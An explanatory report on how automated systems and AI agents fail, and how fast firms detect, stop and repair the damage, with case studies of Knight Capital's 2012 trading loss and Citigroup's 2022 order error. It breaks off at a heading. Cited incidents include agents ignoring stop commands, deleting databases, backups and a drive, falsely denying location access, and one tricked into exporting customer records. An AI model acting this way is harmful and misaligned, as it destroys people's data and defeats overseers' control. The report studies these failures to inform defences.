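# When company AI and automation act wrongly or too late: detection, intervention and traceability

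## How a mistake by an automated system becomes a loss

Companies let software carry out many routine actions without a person checking each one. Programs place trades, change computer network settings, issue refunds, keep accounts and steer cars. Much of this software is *automation*, which acts by fixed rules and need not involve AI. An example is a program that sells a share when the price falls below a set level. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as databases, payment systems or command lines (windows in which typed instructions run directly on a computer). Someone gives the agent a goal, such as clearing a backlog of refund requests, and the agent works out the steps.

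*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes traditional software as deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output, whereas an agent may take different steps on two runs of the same request. An engineer investigating a failure in a conventional program can often run it again and watch it fail, but this may not work with an agent.

Many large firms are past the trial stage with AI agents. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisations were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Older automation is still better documented. Regulators, courts and public inquiries have reconstructed some of its failures in great detail, but few agent incidents have been examined as closely yet.

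The *deployer* is the organisation that uses a system, as distinct from the company that built it. Deployers have a lot of influence over how far a mistake goes before it is stopped. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents and found that people's ability to see, stop or undo an agent's actions depended heavily on how much the agent completed between one point of human involvement and the next. The same model on the same task can therefore fail differently in two companies. The paper's definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants, and it covers only incidents that became public, so it is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they do.

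### Four kinds of opacity

An *opaque system* is one whose operators cannot readily tell what it is doing, why, or with whose permission. Opacity depends on the observer as well as the machine. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a system may be understandable in principle but opaque in practice, because the user lacks training or because the model has too many connections for anyone to inspect. Academic writing often starts from Jenna Burrell's 2016 account, which, as *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarizes it, traces opacity to corporate or state secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. That account mostly concerns why people fail to understand an algorithm's decisions. Someone responsible for a running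 system needs to know more than that, so it helps to separate four kinds of opacity.

*Unreadable reasons* are the kind most people think of. When a bank's model turns down a loan application, for example, the loan officer may see a score but have no explanation to pass on, because the model combines its inputs in ways that match no argument a person would make. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this "cognitive mismatch". A company's claim that its model can't be explained deserves some scepticism. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that data scientists have rigorous ways to interpret such models, that disclosing a system's objectives or training data already allows useful scrutiny, and that inscrutability can suit decision-makers who want to avoid accountability.

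*Unseen current state* means nobody can tell what the system is doing now, has already done or will do next. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a person's computer, to clean up a desktop. The user could not see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

*Unknown permissions* arise because the person who gives a system a credential (a password, key or token) often has only a rough idea of its *permission scope*, the set of systems and operations it allows the holder to use. In another case from the same collection, Snapchat's chatbot My AI told a user that it had no access to the user's location, then named the nearest McDonald's. In an office, the same problem could occur when staff connect an assistant to the company calendar with a login that also opens the payroll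 files.

*Closed supplier software* prevents the deployer from inspecting the system it uses. A hotel that rents its pricing software sees each morning's room rates, but the supplier keeps the code and perhaps the detailed logs. If a suite goes on sale for $9, the hotel can correct the price and call the supplier, but even skilled technical staff at the hotel cannot look for the fault themselves.

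A programmer with the code can usually trace the rules behind a conventional automated system's actions. Its operators may still know little about its current state, its permissions or the inner workings of a supplier's product. While a mistake is in progress, filling those gaps is usually more urgent than explaining the mistake. An operator can switch off a system without understanding why it misbehaved, but needs to know that it is misbehaving and what it can reach.

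### From the wrong action to the explanation

An incident typically passes through seven stages: a wrong action, its effect, detection, a decision, the stop, repair and explanation.

A wrong action may have no visible effect until many steps later. Huo and colleagues contrast a traditional program, which may raise an error at the point of failure, with an agent that fails silently. The agent misreads an instruction at its first step, builds on the misreading for dozens more steps, and produces recognisably wrong output only at the end.

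*Time to detect* runs from the first wrong action until someone responsible knows about it. It can be long even when the error is simple. Wang and colleagues report that an agent from Lovable, a service that builds web applications, reversed the logic of an access check, so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing in the publishing process caught the error, and more than 170 applications went live with it. Time to detect also includes delays in the monitoring itself. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022), a guide for Google's customers on setting reliability targets, gives the example of alerts that come five minutes late because the logs they rely on take five minutes to arrive.

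*Time to stop* runs from detection until no further wrong action takes effect. It includes the time people spend deciding whether the alarm is real, whether halting the system would do more damage than letting it run, and who has the authority to halt it. The stop also has to work. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a director at Meta saw an agent built on the software OpenClaw start mass-deleting her email. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. Many deployers are not confident that they could stop an agent immediately. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports a survey of 1,754 senior leaders at organisations that use agents. In their unaudited answers, 65% said they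 could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, and 52% said they monitored most or all of their agents live.

*Time to restore* runs from the stop until service, data or money is back in order. A common method is *rollback*, returning a system to an earlier state. Sachto advises engineers to roll back a faulty release, or divert traffic from it, before they look for the root cause, because customers care only that the service works again.

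The explanation therefore often comes last, if it comes at all. *Traceability* is the ability to establish afterwards what acted, on whose instruction, with which permission and to what effect. It depends on an *audit log*, a time-stamped record of actions that the actor cannot alter. For agents, Huo and colleagues want investigators to work from the trajectory, the recorded sequence of an agent's reasoning steps, its tool calls and what they returned. They concede that this is laborious, because the trajectory of one long task can exceed a hundred thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), most of them irrelevant to the failure. A trajectory is also not an audit log if the agent can edit it.

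Deployers can put barriers of very different strengths in front of the whole sequence. A *warning* is a message that a person can dismiss, after which the action proceeds. An *approval step* makes the system wait for a person's consent. A *hard limit* is a technical block that neither the program nor its operator can override in the moment. Wang and colleagues found that an agent can skip an approval step, that the step can be missing for the one operation that matters, and that the person approving can fall into the habit of saying yes. They describe a financial firm whose agent exported 45,000 customer records after being tricked by a request that looked like routine administration. The export required no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left.

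Wang and colleagues describe an instruction typed to an agent, such as "do not touch the live database", as a request that the agent weighs against its other instructions. A deployer who wants to be sure the agent leaves the database alone has to remove its access.

### Late and missing actions

So far the mistake has been something the system did. A system can cause the same damage by failing to act, or by acting after the moment has passed. Safety engineers have a careful treatment of this in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of finding hazards in a design before anyone builds it. The handbook lists four ways in which a control action (any command from a controller to the thing it controls) can be unsafe:

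1. The controller does not give the command, and the omission leads to a hazard.
2. The controller gives the command, and the command leads to a hazard.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command lasts too long or stops too soon.

The handbook's running example is the automatic brake of an airliner. Braking during a normal take-off is dangerous because the aircraft may not reach the speed it needs. After touchdown, it is dangerous not to brake, to brake several seconds late, or to release the brakes while the aircraft is still moving fast. The same brake command can be right or wrong depending on the context, so the handbook requires engineers to state the context for every unsafe control action they record. The method considers the worst case, so it lists an action as unsafe if it could end in an accident, even though the crew may well catch it in practice.

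An automated system can also cause a loss by acting too late or not at all. A fraud filter that flags a stolen card an hour after the purchase is too late to help the shop. Missing actions are harder to notice than wrong ones, because a log of what a system did contains no entry for what it failed to do. To detect a missing action, someone has to know that it was due, and the time to detection is measured from when it was due.

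This complicates the decision to stop a system. Switching off an agent that sends marketing emails does little harm. Switching off software that balances the load between data centres stops the balancing altogether, and the operator has perhaps a few minutes to judge whether that is worse than leaving on software that may be acting wrongly.

### Estimating the loss from repeated errors

When a system repeats the same kind of error, a short formula gives a first estimate:

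**loss = (wrong actions per minute × cost of each × minutes until stopped) + cost of repair**

The minutes until stopped are the time to detect plus the time to stop. In an invented example, an online retailer has an agent that issues 120 refunds a minute. This is a plausible job for an agent, since 21% of the organisations in the EY survey let agents initiate financial transactions. After a change to the agent's instructions, 5% of the refunds are wrong, at $80 each, so the retailer makes six wrong refunds and loses $480 every minute. The staff need 40 minutes to notice, 10 to decide what to do and 5 to shut the agent off.

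| Phase | Minutes | Loss in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone notices | 40 | $19,200 |
| Deciding | 10 | $4,800 |
| Carrying out the stop | 5 | $2,400 |
| Total before repair | 55 | $26,400 |

Correcting the mistakes adds to the loss. By then the agent has issued 6,600 refunds, and someone must find the 330 wrong ones, write to the customers and try to get the money back.

Most of the loss comes from the time taken to detect the mistake. Sachto's example of a five-minute log delay would cost this retailer $2,400, as much as the whole shutdown. In her other example, a team gets so many noisy alerts that it notices real problems 30 minutes later, which would cost $14,400. The faster the software acts, the more each minute costs. In 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes.

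A hard limit acts on a different part of the formula by capping the number of actions. Suppose the payment system refuses to pass more than 500 refunds an hour, however many the agent requests. The agent reaches that number after 4 minutes and 10 seconds, with about 25 wrong refunds among the 500, and the loss for the hour stays at about $2,000. Without the limit, staff would have to notice the problem, decide what to do and shut the agent off within that time to keep the loss as low.

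However, the limit also delays correct refunds. In the original 55 minutes the agent issued 6,270 of them, and under the limit all but 475 of those customers are left waiting, which is again the harm of acting too late. A cap of 500 refunds an hour makes sense for a retailer that normally handles 300 an hour, but not for one that normally handles 7,000. The company also still needs to detect the errors. If nobody notices that the agent keeps hitting the limit, losses of $2,000 an hour add up to $48,000 in a day, more than the uncapped agent cost in 55 minutes.

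The formula also treats wrong actions as separate and equally costly, though often they are neither. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer interviewed in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make matters worse by basing further actions on it. A failure may also become a *cascade*, spreading to systems that depend on the one that failed. In both cases the loss per minute grows, so multiplying by a constant rate underestimates the total.

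### Errors that do all their damage at once

The estimate is useless for mistakes that do all their damage at once. Wang and colleagues include the case of a coding agent that deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, together with its backups, in roughly nine seconds. Staff had no time to step in, and there were no further errors to stop. Noticing after one minute instead of 40 saves $18,720 when the retailer's refund agent goes wrong, but it would not bring back customer records that the agent had wiped in a single command if no copy existed. For that kind of mistake, the retailer needs either prevention, through a narrower permission scope, an approval step or a hard limit, or a means of recovery that the agent cannot reach.

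Whether an action can be undone depends less on the command than on the system in which it runs. A deleted file can be restored if a recycle bin holds it for 30 days. Google's Antigravity agent set out to clear one project's cache but deleted a user's entire drive partition. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed. Wang and colleagues conclude that an operation can be undone only if its designers made it preserve what is needed to reverse it. A deployer cannot add this safeguard after the operation has run.

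Researchers have begun to classify agents' actions by how far they can be undone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes reversible, compensable, pausable and irreversible effects, and argues that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it needs before it runs. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) uses five classes, R0 to R4, and supplies a software gate. By default, the gate leaves R0 and R1 actions to the deployer's existing rules and asks for confirmation before any action in R2 to R4. An action's class depends on the recovery mechanisms available to whoever is acting, so the same command could fall into different classes at different companies.

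Compensation is weaker than reversal. An airline can compensate a passenger whose ticket its system wrongly cancelled, but the passenger may still have missed a funeral. Even undoing a command may leave its consequences in place. *When Agents Act Unwatched* gives the example of a developer who restores a file on one computer after the faulty version has already gone out in a release. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that, while testing what it could do with a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and then could not restore the person's place.

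Current agents are poorly equipped to undo their mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and run continuously, distinguishes rolling back an agent's stored facts, a half-finished task, and effects in the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. It finds that rollback is the rarest capability in the systems surveyed, and that rollback of outside effects is rarer still. An agent might correct the false record that led it to pay an invoice but have no way to recover the payment. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that modify themselves, asks deployers to test the rollback procedure and identify the actions it cannot reverse before they switch on a new version. The advice also applies to ordinary automation, where a backup that nobody has ever restored may not work when it is needed.

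### Operational, financial and physical harm

*Operational harm* is the loss of a working service or usable data, such as when a website goes down or staff can no longer tell what a warehouse has in stock. *Financial harm* is money lost or owed because of the mistake, such as incorrect refunds. *Physical harm* is injury, death or damage to property. One incident can cause all three, and an operational outage also causes financial harm once customers cannot buy anything.

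The loss formula suits financial harm best, because each error has a price and the company can often recover part of the money. It works acceptably for operational harm if the deployer can estimate what a minute of downtime costs, though that figure captures little of the harm to customers who needed the service for something urgent. The formula is a poor guide to physical harm. An insurer can put a sum on a broken leg, but the injury can't be undone, and a single late braking command on an aircraft may cause all the damage. Software that moves heavy objects near people therefore needs most of its protection before it acts, and a safe way to stop.

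## Knight Capital, 2012: millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy shares from investors and sell shares to them. It accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs made more than 4 million unintended trades while processing 212 small customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

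The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted this settlement order without admitting or denying the findings. The program was ordinary automation, but Knight's staff could not work out what it was doing while it ran.

### How an abandoned function started trading again

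The program was an order router called SMARS. Knight's other systems passed it a customer's order, called the "parent", and the router sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router might send ten child orders for 100 shares each. It had to count the shares as the trades went through and stop at 1,000.

The router had used a function called Power Peg, which kept such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an incoming order could still activate it. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step earlier in the router's code. It did not retest Power Peg, so it did not discover that the function would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

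This did no harm for seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) announced a trading programme for small investors' orders, to start on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new router code for it. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. A "yes" marked an order for the NYSE programme on servers with the new code, but still activated Power Peg on servers with the old code.

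The router ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were full, but it didn't send this information to the router.

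Failing to update the eighth server might have done little damage on its own. If Power Peg's count of filled shares had still worked, that server would probably have filled each order in the old way and stopped.

### The cost of 45 minutes

Knight made four million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,480 a second and nearly 19,000 for each customer order. They covered 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks. In the other 74 it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later.

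Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, reported the next day that Knight had lost about $10 million a minute. This fits the loss estimate in the previous section, but it is an average that Knight could calculate only afterwards, because the loss depended on the prices it could get for the positions it still held when the trading stopped. Popper explains that Knight's own buying had pushed up the prices of many of the shares, so it had to sell them back for less than it had paid. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, reported that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares at a discount.

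Knight's exposure grew by an average of $148 million a minute during the 45 minutes. Stopping ten minutes earlier would have left Knight with roughly $1.5 billion less to unwind. It is hard to say how much of the $460 million loss this would have prevented, because smaller positions would also have moved prices less.

Knight could not simply cancel the trades, because each involved another party. Exchanges do cancel trades at plainly mistaken prices, but The TRADE reported that the NYSE reviewed 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six. Automatic pauses for sharp price swings stopped trading in five stocks, according to the Daily Maverick (2012). *SEC Technology and Trading Roundtable* (2012), a letter to the SEC from an Industry Working Group of exchanges, trading firms and other market bodies, explains that these safeguards react to prices, while Knight's trading was extreme mainly in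 volume. Still, the SEC counted 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10% while Knight made over half of the trades. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, argued in a statement republished by the law firm CMS (2012) that the safeguards had limited the incident's impact. That may be true for the market as a whole, but they did little for Knight.

On 2 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) put its pre-tax loss at about $440 million, more than its revenue of $289 million for the whole previous quarter. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Associated Press, 2012) reports that investors rescued the firm with $400 million in return for stock convertible into 73% of the company. By the time of that report, Knight had raised its estimate of the trading loss to $461.1 million. The article also reports a further charge of $143 million for damage to the firm's brand and competitive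 position.

### Quick detection, slow intervention

The SEC's order contains few clock times. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues add an analysis of NYSE trading volume. The time of the exchange's first call is less certain because it comes from unnamed people who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012).

| New York time | Event |
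|---|---|
| 8:01 | Knight's systems begin emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 | The market opens, after 97 of these emails |
| About 9:33 | NYSE volume is more than double its recent average |
| About 9:35 | NYSE officials telephone Knight |
| 9:58 | NYSE volume peaks at about six times the average |
| About 10:15 | NYSE volume is close to normal again |

The emails came from a separate group of orders, meant for trading before the market opened, but they had the same cause. They named both the router and a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier. Anyone who read and understood the first one would have had almost an hour and a half to find the eighth server before it did any damage. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Their importance is easy to see in hindsight. Companies therefore need to decide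 in advance which error messages should interrupt a person.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades the systems could not match to a customer's order. Their monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits on each account, so the person watching had to remember those limits. When trading was heavy, PMON also fell behind and its figures became inaccurate. The account mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

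In the earlier refund example, most of the loss built up before anyone noticed the error, but people at Knight knew something was wrong for most of the 45 minutes. They spent that time looking for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

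Traders at other firms could not understand the delay. "Even just a minute or two would have been surprising to me," David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues. Many firms had a single command that stopped all trading. Knight may have had more reason to hesitate than most. In Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012), Bernard Donefer, a professor of information systems, points out that market makers have to stay in the market, while other high-speed traders can leave whenever they like. This obligation had an exception for major errors, but someone at Knight had to be willing to declare one.

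It is unclear who ended the trading. The SEC's order refers to when Knight stopped sending orders, but the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources said the NYSE called several times and then decided to shut the firm off.

### Why removing the new code made things worse

While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Flagged orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too. The SEC's order does not give a time for the removal, so there is no way to tell whether it caused the peak in volume at 9:58.

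Rolling back the new software was reasonable. The software had gone into use that morning and the trouble had started at the opening bell, so it looked like the cause. Rolling back first, as Sachto advises, usually works because the old version was running safely the day before.

Knight's old code had been safe only because no orders were activating Power Peg. The update put new code on the servers and gave the flag on incoming orders a new use, but staff reversed only the code. Orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", which activated Power Peg in the old code. A complete rollback would also have stopped the flagged orders or removed the flag from them.

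Staff could have found the faulty server by counting child orders per server, since only one of the eight was malfunctioning at first. But they would have had to think of checking, and then realise that the faulty server was the one they had not changed. They could have disconnected the whole router without knowing which server was at fault.

Knight's attempt to fix its problem made it worse, and the same thing happened at another trading firm. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), which draws on interviews with more than 30 people and firms in the industry, describes the case. An algorithm had run out of control, and the correction to its code introduced a bug that sent a second algorithm out of control.

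### The Market Access Rule

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of loss. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The SEC's release explaining the rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, describes a hypothetical faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

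The rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject two kinds of order:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm itself past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they seem to be duplicates.

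The broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. In the release, the SEC insisted that the financial controls be automatic and act before an order reaches the exchange. It also wanted firms to measure their exposure by the orders they had sent, filled or not, because a fast program can build a large exposure before anyone looks at the completed trades.

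Knight had controls at earlier points in its systems, but very little at the router, the last point before the market. One control there capped how far an order's price could be from the market price. It did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, as the 212 had. The SEC found that Knight lacked:

- a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it;
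- a procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally;
- a capital limit for the whole firm that would automatically block further orders;
- a written procedure for installing router code, with a second person to check the work;
- a requirement to retest unused code after changing it;
- instructions for staff on how to respond to a serious incident.

Knight had the means to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had a system that shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices to the market and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Similarly, when staff reviewed the firm's controls under the new rule, they listed the existing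 ones and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5, and it read the rule broadly. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay*, some of the findings, such as those on retesting old code and checking new installations, resembled a separate regulation on trading systems that the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted.

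### How an automatic limit would have stopped the router

A comparison of orders in with orders out would have worked like this for a customer who wanted 1,000 shares:

1. The order enters the router, and a separate control program records the 1,000 shares.
2. The control adds up the shares in each child order that leaves, and subtracts any that go unfilled.
3. The total reaches 1,000, but the router tries to send another child order for 100.
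4. The control blocks that order. After a few more attempts, it disconnects the router and alerts the staff.

The control has to count shares independently of the router, because the router's own count had failed. A loose limit would have been enough. Knight traded an average of 1.87 million shares for each customer order. If the typical order was for 1,000 shares (the SEC says only that the orders were small), a limit of ten times that size would have let through about 0.5% of the shares Knight traded.

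A capital limit needs no information about customers' orders. Suppose Knight had allowed the router at most $100 million of exposure:

1. Before each child order leaves, the control adds its value to the router's existing positions and unfilled orders.
2. If the total is below $100 million, the order goes out.
3. If the order would take the total above $100 million, the control rejects it, along with any later order that would increase the exposure.

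At that morning's average pace, the router would have reached the $100 million limit in about 40 seconds. It would probably have taken longer, because NYSE volume rose gradually after the opening, but the exposure would still have stopped there. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which on $100 million would have been about $7 million. The account where the positions were building up already had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it triggered no automatic action, and Knight's final positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount.

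Knight needed a control that blocked the orders whether or not anyone understood them. An automatic alert on the account would have helped a little, but staff were already looking at the positions, and a trader can dismiss a warning, as happened at Citigroup in 2022.

Comparing incoming with outgoing orders does not catch a customer order that was wrong to begin with, and a capital limit misses any error that stays below it. One exchange told the Chicago Fed that such a limit could miss an algorithm that built up a position slowly. The Chicago Fed suggested several controls that might have contained Knight's loss, including a cap on the number of orders in a given period and a limit on losses. The loss limit might have reacted late, because Knight's own buying was propping up the prices that a system would have used to value the shares it held.

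### When a limit blocks legitimate trades

Before the SEC adopted the rule, SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, told it that duplicate filters would be hard to set and asked for flexibility so that firms would not reject genuine orders. Ten identical orders for 100 shares might be a software fault, or they might come from an investor deliberately buying 1,000 shares in small pieces. The SEC replied that firms could adjust their filters to the customer, with more tolerance for a high-speed trader than for a private investor. Some traders also send many orders and expect only a few to be filled, so counting every order in full would quickly use up a capital limit. The SEC allowed firms to discount unfilled orders if they kept checking their estimates of how many would be filled.

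Checks also slow down trades, and fast traders compete on speed. Among the firms the Chicago Fed interviewed, most of those that had built their own trading systems used fewer checks on some strategies to make them faster. Two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money had lost control of at least one algorithm.

The hardest part of setting a limit for a market maker is choosing the amount. A limit based on an average day could stop the firm from trading on a very busy one, when investors most need someone to trade with, but a limit based on the busiest day of the year lets a larger mistake through on a quiet morning. Knight still had a wide range of workable limits. Even a very generous one of $1 billion would have kept its positions to about 15% of the size they reached. The router handled only about 1% of US share trading, so a false alarm that stopped it would have cost much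 less than shutting down the whole firm.

At a public SEC roundtable in October 2012, nearly everyone supported some kind of "kill switch" to stop runaway trading, according to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012), though some urged caution about how to introduce it. The exchanges in the Industry Working Group had proposed that each exchange track its members' exposure, alert a firm as it approached its limit, and disconnect it at the limit. Someone with authority at the firm would then have to confirm by voice before the firm could trade again. The limits could rise on busy days to reduce false alarms. Markets Media reported that the exchanges Direct Edge and Bats soon introduced automatic and manual kill switches.

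The exchanges' proposal also let a firm raise its own limit after an alert if it found a good reason for the extra trading. This is useful when heavy trading is genuine, but it also lets people raise the limit under pressure. At Knight, the decision would have fallen to staff who could see the positions growing but did not know where they came from.

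## Citigroup, 2022: a trading error that warnings did not stop

Unlike Knight Capital, which had very few controls at the last point before the market, Citigroup's trading business in London had many. On 2 May 2022, a trader there meant to sell about $58 million of European shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. Automatic blocks stopped about $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed the warnings about the rest, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes before the trader found the mistake and cancelled the order. Citigroup lost $48 million.

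Two UK regulators investigated Citigroup. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) sets a fine of £27,766,200 and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) a further £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Those rules require firms to set trading limits and prevent mistaken orders, much as the Market Access Rule does in the US.

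### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client had asked Citigroup to sell futures on a worldwide share index. To offset part of the risk, the trader planned to sell a "basket" of European shares, a single order covering many stocks. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets was unavailable, so at 8:54 the trader typed the order directly into the desk's order system, PTE.

PTE had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, each of which was worth about $7,700. PTE then created 349 orders, each for a different stock, across 13 countries.

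The trader checked the total, but the field they used showed the expected figure, −58,000,000, despite the mistake. That field multiplies the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down that morning, and PTE used −1 in place of the missing price. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total. A blank field would have been safer, because the trader might then have looked at one of the others.

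### What each control caught

The order went from PTE to CitiSmart, an electronic trading system that splits orders into small pieces and sends them to exchanges over the day.

| Step | What happened | What could still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits in PTE | Cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion | 291 orders, $196 billion |
| Warnings in PTE | The trader overrode them all | 291 orders, $196 billion |
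| Final confirmation in PTE | The trader clicked "OK" | 291 orders, $196 billion |
| Entry checks in CitiSmart | Rejected 7 orders worth $7 billion | 284 orders, $189 billion |
| Controls during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion | 42 orders, $24.6 billion |
| Cancellation at 9:10:30 | The trader cancelled the order | Nothing, but the bank had sold $1.4 billion |

PTE's hard limits applied to each stock separately and cancelled any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The FCA considered $2 billion too high to be effective, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days after the incident. The orders that got through averaged about $670 million, so the lower limit would have stopped many of them. One order in six broke a hard limit, which was a strong sign that the whole basket was wrong, but PTE cancelled only those orders and let the trader send the rest.

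CitiSmart rejected the seven orders because some data was missing and some exchanges were closed for a public holiday, not because the orders were too large. So $7 billion of the $255 billion blocked was stopped by chance.

Once trading began, CitiSmart suspended most of the remaining orders, largely because it was sending messages to the exchanges too fast. Another control, which suspends trading in a stock when its price moves too far, suspended only eight orders. Citigroup had raised that control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed the change for two years. The PRA concluded that the bank would have sold significantly less with the threshold at 5%.

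CitiSmart spread orders over the day to get a good price, which also limited the damage. In 14 minutes the bank sold less than 1% of the $189 billion, at about $100 million a minute. Knight's exposure had grown by an average of $148 million a minute over 45 minutes. Even at Citigroup's slower pace, an index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

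Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket, although the equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013. The New York limit was $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA found that the same control in London would have cancelled every order, as would a limit that compared each order with the stock's usual daily trading volume. London applied a volume limit to orders sent directly to exchanges, but not to those sent through CitiSmart's algorithms. Citigroup added both missing controls on 13 May.

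A $4 billion limit is nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell. It is low enough to block an order more than 7,000 times too large, but a trader who typed one extra zero and sold $580 million would stay well below it. Warnings might help with smaller errors like that.

### 711 warnings in one box

At 8:56, PTE opened a single box containing 711 messages. The box showed 18 lines at a time, so the trader would have had to scroll through another 39 screens to read them all. The same list held 65 messages reporting hard limits and 646 warnings that the trader could override. The box offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader could choose either without scrolling.

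The most useful warning was at the bottom of the list, where traders had to scroll to see it. PTE warned traders about any basket worth more than $100 million, which would have pointed directly to the mistake. But the missing price data affected this warning too, so instead of giving the basket's total value (the "wave notional"), it read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found."

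After overriding the warnings, the trader saw a short confirmation box with the number of orders, 291, and their correct total value, about $196 billion, and clicked "OK". The regulators mainly criticized the crowded warning box. A better design would probably have helped, but the trader went ahead even after the second box showed the correct total without any scrolling.

Citigroup had reason to suspect that its traders were dismissing warnings out of habit. In August 2020, the bank's internal auditors reported that nobody in the region was checking whether traders' overrides in PTE were appropriate. After a smaller incident on the same desk that November, a trader explained that the warning box came up frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. A record of overrides could have shown which warnings traders almost always dismissed, and the bank could then have removed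 or tightened them.

### How the monitoring staff missed the order

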